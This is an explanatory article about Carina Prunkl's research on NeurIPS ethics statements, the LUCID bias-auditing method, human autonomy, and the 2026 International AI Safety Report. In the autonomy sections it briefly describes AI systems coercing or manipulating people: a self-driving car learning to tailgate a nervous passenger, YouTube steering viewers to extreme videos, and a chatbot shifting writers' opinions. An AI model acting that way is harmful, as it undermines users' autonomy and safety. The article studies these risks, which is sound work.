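The rule had little force in its first year. NeurIPS said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Separately, reviewers could flag ethical concerns. The organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

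### What researchers wrote, and what NeurIPS asks now

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 NeurIPS proceedings. The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, and the shortest were just "Not applicable". About 10% of papers effectively opted out. The share was 25% for theory and 2% for applications, which is unsurprising because NeurIPS had allowed very theoretical papers to opt out.

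On average, the statements used synonyms for "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. The researchers call this a crude measure, partly because an author can imply a benefit, such as a use in healthcare, without using a positive word. Closer reading supports the same conclusion. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed 300 of the statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and found some that discussed only benefits. In one, the researchers wrote that their work put nobody at a disadvantage.

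Ashurst and colleagues compared these results with the lists Ashurst had drawn up with Prunkl. They found evidence of reflection, since even 75% of theory papers included some statement, and of coordination, since privacy, fairness, robustness and safety came up repeatedly. They also found signs of poor quality and of ethics being trivialised. The statements do not show whether any researcher changed a project as a result, which would be the most valuable effect. Many authors probably spent little time on them. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, and most of those who had written a statement spent less than two hours on it.

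In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on responsible research, which included a question on whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit, though NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reproduces a version of the checklist that researchers were using that year. One question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects. Authors who answer "No" or "N/A" should explain why, and those doing foundational research should point out any direct path to a harmful use. The examples of harm include disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions and loss of privacy, and nearly all of them fall on the near-term side of the old division between near-term and long-term concerns.

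Researchers can easily tick the box for discussing positive and negative effects without discussing both. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) answers "Yes" to the question about them, but its justification mentions only positive effects. One paper cannot show how common this is, but Prunkl and colleagues had feared this sort of box-ticking.

### LUCID: working backwards from a decision

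Prunkl has also worked on ways for outsiders to check AI systems. She and dozens of others wrote the 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which proposed ways for developers to make claims about their systems that other people can verify. Her more technical work with Mazijn, Andres Algaba, Jan Danckaert and Vincent Ginis dealt with discrimination.

The usual test for discrimination compares a model's decisions across groups, but the result depends on the choice of measure, and the comparison doesn't explain why the model makes those decisions. In *LUCID–GAN*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. It made this favourable prediction for 31% of men and 11% of women, which looks unfair. Among people who did earn that much, however, the rates were almost equal, at 73% for men and 72% for women.

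Mazijn, Prunkl and colleagues (2023), in *LUCID*, start instead from the decision and work back to the sort of person the model would most like to see. The name stands for "Locating Unfairness through Canonical Inverse Design", and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a trained model and keep its internal settings fixed.
2. Make up 1,000 imaginary people, with every characteristic chosen at random, so that men and women are equally common and so are all racial groups.
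3. Calculate how a small change in each characteristic would move the model's prediction towards the preferred answer, such as "grant the loan".
4. Change each imaginary person slightly in that direction, and repeat 200 times.
5. Compare the final group, called the canonical set, with the random one.

Each step replaces a person's characteristics x with x − α∇ₓℓ, where ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the preferred answer, ∇ₓℓ is the direction of change in x that increases that distance fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Developers train neural networks in much the same way, except that they adjust the model and keep the data fixed. If the group starts half male and ends mostly male, the model favours men.

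In the preprint *LUCID*, Mazijn, Prunkl and colleagues (2022) tested the method on two standard data sets. On the first, which contained income data, the model favoured certain values for sex, marital status and family relationship, as well as higher age, more education and longer working hours. The mix of races stayed even. The second data set came from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A model trained on it to predict reoffending within two years favoured women and Asian people.

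They also reported that the usual measures found a racial bias in the income model where LUCID found none. That comparison is unreliable because the preprint gives the same figures for the five racial groups as for five kinds of family relationship, probably because of a copying error. The later income model in *LUCID–GAN* had quite different rates by race.

A model could still discriminate even if its canonical set had an even racial mix. Models often discriminate through proxies, which are facts that correlate with race, such as postcode. LUCID starts from people whose characteristics are random and unrelated, which removes the correlations that proxies depend on. It also searches for the people a model rates most highly, although bias may matter more for those near the cutoff between yes and no. It can also produce impossible people, and it works only on models for which the calculation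 in step 3 is possible, which excludes the decision trees often used on this kind of data.

The team built LUCID-GAN to address several of these problems. One program generates records to match a given prediction, and another tries to distinguish them from real ones, until the generated records look realistic. An auditor needs only a sample of records and the model's predictions for them. The auditor then generates records of people the model would approve and of people it would reject, and compares the two sets.

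Researchers can also use this version to look for proxies. Algaba and colleagues retrained their models without information on race or sex, then added both back to the invented records. On the COMPAS data, the difference between men and women almost disappeared but the racial differences stayed much the same, which suggests that other facts were acting as proxies for race. On the income data, both differences remained.

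The drawback of this flexibility is that LUCID-GAN no longer examines the model's internal workings. It learns which characteristics occur with which predictions, and these may occur together for reasons other than how the model weighs those characteristics. For example, the researchers found a strong preference for husbands on the income data, although the model gave wives a favourable prediction slightly more often (47.0% against 45.6%). This may be partly because the data contain many more husbands than wives, so husbands would make up much of any group with favourable predictions. Algaba and colleagues present such results as signs of possible discrimination, for people to investigate alongside the usual measures.

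## Human autonomy and the International AI Safety Report

Prunkl's project on human autonomy responded to ethical guidelines that called for protecting autonomy from AI but differed on what this involved. The European Commission's expert group on AI made respect for autonomy the first of its four principles, and took it to rule out "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation" by AI systems. Another European statement called for control over autonomous systems and knowledge about them. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who proposed a unified set of principles for AI, wanted to protect people's power to make decisions. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, left the word undefined.

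Prunkl took up the problem in a three-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2022. In the freely available text, *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl 2023), she argues that these guidelines leave policymakers with a patchwork. For example, preventing online manipulation of voters, which Cambridge Analytica attempted, takes quite different measures from giving passengers authority over a driverless car. In a longer article in 2024, she added that people who use one word for different worries will misunderstand each other, and that nobody can assess AI's effects on autonomy systematically without first separating those worries.

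### Authenticity and agency

Her definition of autonomy has two dimensions. The internal one, authenticity, requires that a person's beliefs and values really are their own. The external one, agency, requires that the person can act on them and has meaningful options to choose from.

| | Authenticity | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | competence, such as self-control and adequate information; motives that reflect the person's inner self | basic freedoms, such as political speech; real access to opportunities |
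| Threats from AI | manipulation, deception, preferences that adapt to what a system offers | biased decisions about healthcare, surveillance, loss of skill in making decisions, paternalism |
| What policymakers must settle | which kinds of influence are acceptable | which freedoms and options are essential, and how to trade them off |

The division closely follows one that the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie drew in 2014 between self-governance and self-determination, and Prunkl does not present it as new. Prunkl also takes the freedom and opportunity conditions directly from Mackenzie. Prunkl's contribution is to use the division to sort the policy debate. The Commission's experts were mainly concerned with authenticity, while people who want humans to keep control of decisions are concerned with agency.

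Each dimension needs its own kind of evidence and its own rules. For authenticity, Prunkl draws on the philosopher John Christman, who counts a desire as authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. To tell whether a system manipulates people, researchers therefore have to find out whether users still endorse their decisions after thinking them over, because behaviour alone does not show this. Agency depends more on how organisations deploy a system than on how engineers build it. A well-designed facial recognition system can still serve mass surveillance, so a government may need to ban particular uses, as the Commission proposed for real-time biometric identification at a distance.

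Competence probably belongs to both agency and authenticity, since people need it to form their own judgements and to act on them. In the 2022 comment, Prunkl lists losing the ability to make decisions as a threat to agency, but in the 2024 article she treats competence as a condition of authenticity.

### Preferences that adapt to a recommender system

Prunkl's most detailed example is adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want what is available to them. It involves no lies and perhaps no manipulator. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated it with the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides he does not want them. Elster thought such preferences were not autonomous, though some philosophers disagree. Feminist philosophers have applied the idea to people who live under oppressive norms and come to embrace them.

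Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products each user sees, also narrow people's options. In a 2013 study, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found that an algorithm's recommendations significantly influenced how people rated videos. Prunkl accepts that nobody could navigate a large platform without some filtering, so some adaptation seems unavoidable, and she asks when it undermines autonomy.

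She imagines a member of an ethnic minority in the United States whose recommendations constantly reflect the culture of the white population. Each recommendation seems harmless, but together they may alienate her or change what she wants and how she sees herself. Whether she has lost autonomy depends on the theory:

- **Procedural accounts** ask how she came to hold her desires and whether she identifies with them on reflection. They set no limits on what she may want, and philosophers disagree about whether they always count adaptation as a loss. Christman's version also requires that nothing distorts her reflection. Prunkl argues that a recommender system does distort it, because users usually cannot change the pattern or see what the system left out.
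- **Substantive accounts** set moral standards for the desires themselves, or require something like self-respect. On these accounts, the problem is that the platform offers her morally inadequate options.

The disagreement affects policy. Someone persuaded by the procedural argument will want platforms to explain their recommendations, while the substantive argument leads to disputes over content, such as hate speech.

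Prunkl's use of Christman may make the standard for autonomy too strict. Newspaper readers cannot see the stories an editor rejected either, so if hidden selection is enough to distort reflection, few opinions would count as autonomous. She needs a criterion for how much selection is too much. The study of video ratings does not provide one, because changing how someone rates a video is very different from changing their sense of self.

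### AI as a tool and as an agent

In the 2024 article, Prunkl also distinguishes AI that people use as a tool from AI that acts as an agent, finding its own means to a goal. (An AI agent in this sense has nothing to do with agency as a dimension of human autonomy.)

Her example of AI as a tool is an experiment that Adam Kramer and colleagues ran on Facebook and published in 2014. They changed users' feeds to show mostly positive or mostly negative posts from friends, and users then wrote more posts of the kind they had seen. Prunkl counts this as manipulation because the users did not know about it and it exploited their empathy. The researchers had decided in advance what kind of post to show, and they used the AI system to show it on a large scale.

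As an example of an agent, Prunkl borrows a hypothetical case from El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues. One self-driving car follows another down a narrow lane, and each is learning to reach its destination safely and as fast as possible. Adam, a nervous passenger in the front car, keeps braking, which also delays Beatrix in the car behind. But he does not brake when her car is very close, because he fears a crash. Beatrix's car could therefore learn to tailgate him. Nobody would have programmed it to coerce Adam, and its engineers might not have foreseen that it would.

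YouTube's recommendations fall in between. The company wanted to suggest relevant videos but measured relevance by the time people spent on the site. In 2018 it became public that the algorithm was leading viewers to increasingly extreme and conspiratorial videos. YouTube's programmers had not chosen that content and probably did not want it, but the company had a commercial interest in the viewing time and tolerated the result.

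Prunkl warns that the categories overlap. Beatrix's car is also a tool for getting her somewhere, and Facebook's system had a small degree of agency because it selected the individual posts. She uses the distinction to identify where people can intervene. Rules can limit the purposes and contexts in which people use a system, but systems that may find unexpected strategies also need testing and safety mechanisms during development. The YouTube case suggests that people could also intervene in the company's choice of what the system should maximise.

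### Whether autonomous machines make people less autonomous

Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without human control. Floridi and Cowls feared that growing machine autonomy might undermine human autonomy, and a 1997 paper on vehicles described a transfer of autonomy from people to machines. Prunkl argues in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?* that the two kinds have little in common beyond the name. Human autonomy involves forming beliefs and values, which current machines do not do, though she leaves open whether they ever could.

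Prunkl tests the fear of a trade-off with an example involving only people. Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose what he likes. She has delegated a task but hardly given up her autonomy, since she asked him freely and knew what she was asking. If she had no time to shop and had to ask him, she would depend on him. Prunkl does not think dependence alone settles whether Sarah has lost autonomy, because everyone depends on other people and on technologies such as electricity. She thinks the answer rests on whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible.

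She concludes that there is no inherent trade-off. An automated loan decision can seriously limit someone's choices, but the harm comes from the lost options rather than the lack of a human operator. Sahlgren and Laitinen reach a similar conclusion in *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, attributing most conflicts between AI and autonomy to design choices that people could change, such as a lack of transparency.

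This shows that conflict is avoidable, but not that it is unlikely. Sarah can do her own shopping next week, but someone who has delegated a skilled task for years may be unable to do it themselves again. Prunkl lists this loss of competence as a threat, and she accepts that risks to agency may grow as AI spreads. A long series of free choices to delegate could therefore leave a person less autonomous, and people will probably delegate more to machines that need less supervision.

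*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. Prunkl, by contrast, expects societies to trade some freedoms against others and asks them to do so openly.

### Recognition, measurement and later work

Prunkl acknowledges that autonomy has other dimensions. It can also be a status that people have when others recognise their right to run their own lives. A car that overrides a driver's risky manoeuvre may keep the driver safe but fail to respect that status. Mackenzie's third dimension, self-authorisation, concerns whether people regard themselves as entitled to decide, and it requires self-respect.

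Sahlgren and Laitinen give these relations between people a larger place. Their list of violations includes software that predicts a person's gender or emotions when that person has the authority to say what those are. Prunkl's two main dimensions do not capture this case well, because the person may still hold their own beliefs and have all their options. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, rejects the idea of a stable inner self and describes autonomy as a process that depends on the body and its surroundings. Autonomy then falls on a scale from 0 (complete determination by outside forces) to 1 (self-determination). Much of this is compatible with Prunkl's view, since she denies that autonomy requires independence. But it challenges her use of the phrase "inner self", which she leaves other theories to define.

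A more practical weakness is that her account offers no way to measure autonomy. Prunkl hopes that researchers will follow the example of algorithmic fairness, where they have developed many imperfect measures for different settings. Psychologists who work on self-determination theory, a theory of human motivation, already have measures for one conception of autonomy. Because authenticity depends partly on a person's own point of view, researchers will also have to ask the people affected, but someone whom a system has successfully manipulated may report feeling free.

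Researchers have since taken up parts of this vocabulary, though not always from Prunkl, and the disagreement over definitions that she described in 2022 continues. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) treats authenticity and agency as essential to autonomy, and notes that European regulations often use the word although it has no agreed definition. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites her 2024 article on online manipulation, which covers only part of her account. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of human-computer interaction research, instead groups manipulation and over-reliance under agency and autonomy, but links authenticity to ownership and self-expression.

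### The International AI Safety Report

Her terms reached a much wider readership in February 2026 with the second International AI Safety Report. She and Clare were its lead writers, as they had been for the series' second "key update" in November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

The lead writers worked with chapter leads and a writing team of more than 30 people under Bengio, who had ultimate responsibility. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Several of Prunkl's former colleagues and co-authors, including Dafoe, Anderljung and Whittlestone, were informal reviewers. The writers had full discretion over the content but made no policy recommendations, and the report carries a disclaimer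 that the text may not represent the views of any individual contributor. The chapter on autonomy cites Prunkl's 2022 comment, but Bengio and colleagues do not identify who drafted the chapter.

They define autonomy through authenticity and agency, and add competence as a third element that supports both. This resolves the uncertainty in Prunkl's own papers about where competence belongs. Most of their evidence is about competence:

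- **Skills:** three months after the introduction of AI support, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it had fallen by about 6%. This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have contributed.
- **Critical thinking:** among 666 people, those who used AI tools more rated themselves lower on habits of critical thinking. This correlation does not show which came first.
- **Automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs: in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. People with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer.

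Some findings concern authenticity. In one study, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated chatbot shifted their views towards its suggestions. Evidence on AI companions, chatbots that people use for emotional connection, is mixed. Some studies associate heavy use with loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be roughly a million of the about 700 million users at the time.

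Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, but some evidence that specialist chatbots help people manage depression. They also describe possible remedies, such as "reliance drills", in which organisations test whether staff depend too much on AI. But people often delegate because it is convenient, so a remedy that makes them do the work themselves removes some of the benefit. Long-term studies are rare, and few independent researchers have access to data on how people use these systems.

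Agency, in Prunkl's sense of freedom and opportunity, gets much less attention. One reason is that the 2026 report has a narrower scope than the first edition, which also covered bias and privacy. One of her main examples of lost opportunity, a biased algorithm that denies someone healthcare, falls largely outside the new scope.

Several institutions that publicised the report had links to it. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, listed the report, by Bengio and colleagues, among its research under the names of two contributors. The Australian government's page on the report names the Australians who took part. In the Centre for Digital Policy's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), Susan Leavy, one of the report's senior advisers, said that when people outsource their thinking to AI or use it socially, "we don't really understand the effects and the risks". Her comment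 is a fair summary of the evidence on autonomy, but she helped with the report.

Prunkl's recorded roles in the series are on the 2025 updates and the 2026 edition. Bengio also co-chairs a separate United Nations scientific panel on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's preliminary findings in July covered autonomy and child safety.

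### Human oversight, evaluation and children's agency

Automation bias is also a problem for human oversight, one of Prunkl's current subjects. Requiring a person to approve an AI system's decisions does little good if that person accepts the system's mistakes because correcting them is tiresome. Meaningful oversight presumably requires enough skill and time to spot an error and the authority to act on it. Prunkl is also interested in evaluation, especially in how researchers specify a problem before testing for it. This bears on autonomy because a test of manipulation needs an agreed account of which influences count as manipulation.

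CHAILD, the project on children's agency, deals with these questions for children, whose skills and values are still developing. In September 2024, another Oxford project, EWADA (2024), announced two years of funding for CHAILD, which Shadbolt and Zhao lead. *How can AI support children's agency?* (Dias Duran, 2026) lists Prunkl alongside co-investigators including education researchers at University College London and Beeban Kidron of the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online.

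The University of Oxford says most current approaches to children's digital lives are restrictive and protective, and give children too little room to make choices suited to their age. It accepts that children under five may find it difficult to make meaningful decisions. According to Oxford CCAI's *CHAILD*, the team plans to develop design principles with others, test prototypes and find ways to measure agency.

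Prunkl also co-authored the project's review of earlier research, *Agency in Child–AI Interaction*, with Voysey, Vizgirda and colleagues. They found that researchers looked for agency in children's planning and self-regulation, their attempts to control AI systems, and their criticism and redesign of existing ones. Planning and self-regulation are closer to what Prunkl calls competence than to freedom or opportunity. Voysey and colleagues ask researchers to define agency more clearly, using existing frameworks, and to study it through children's relationships with others.
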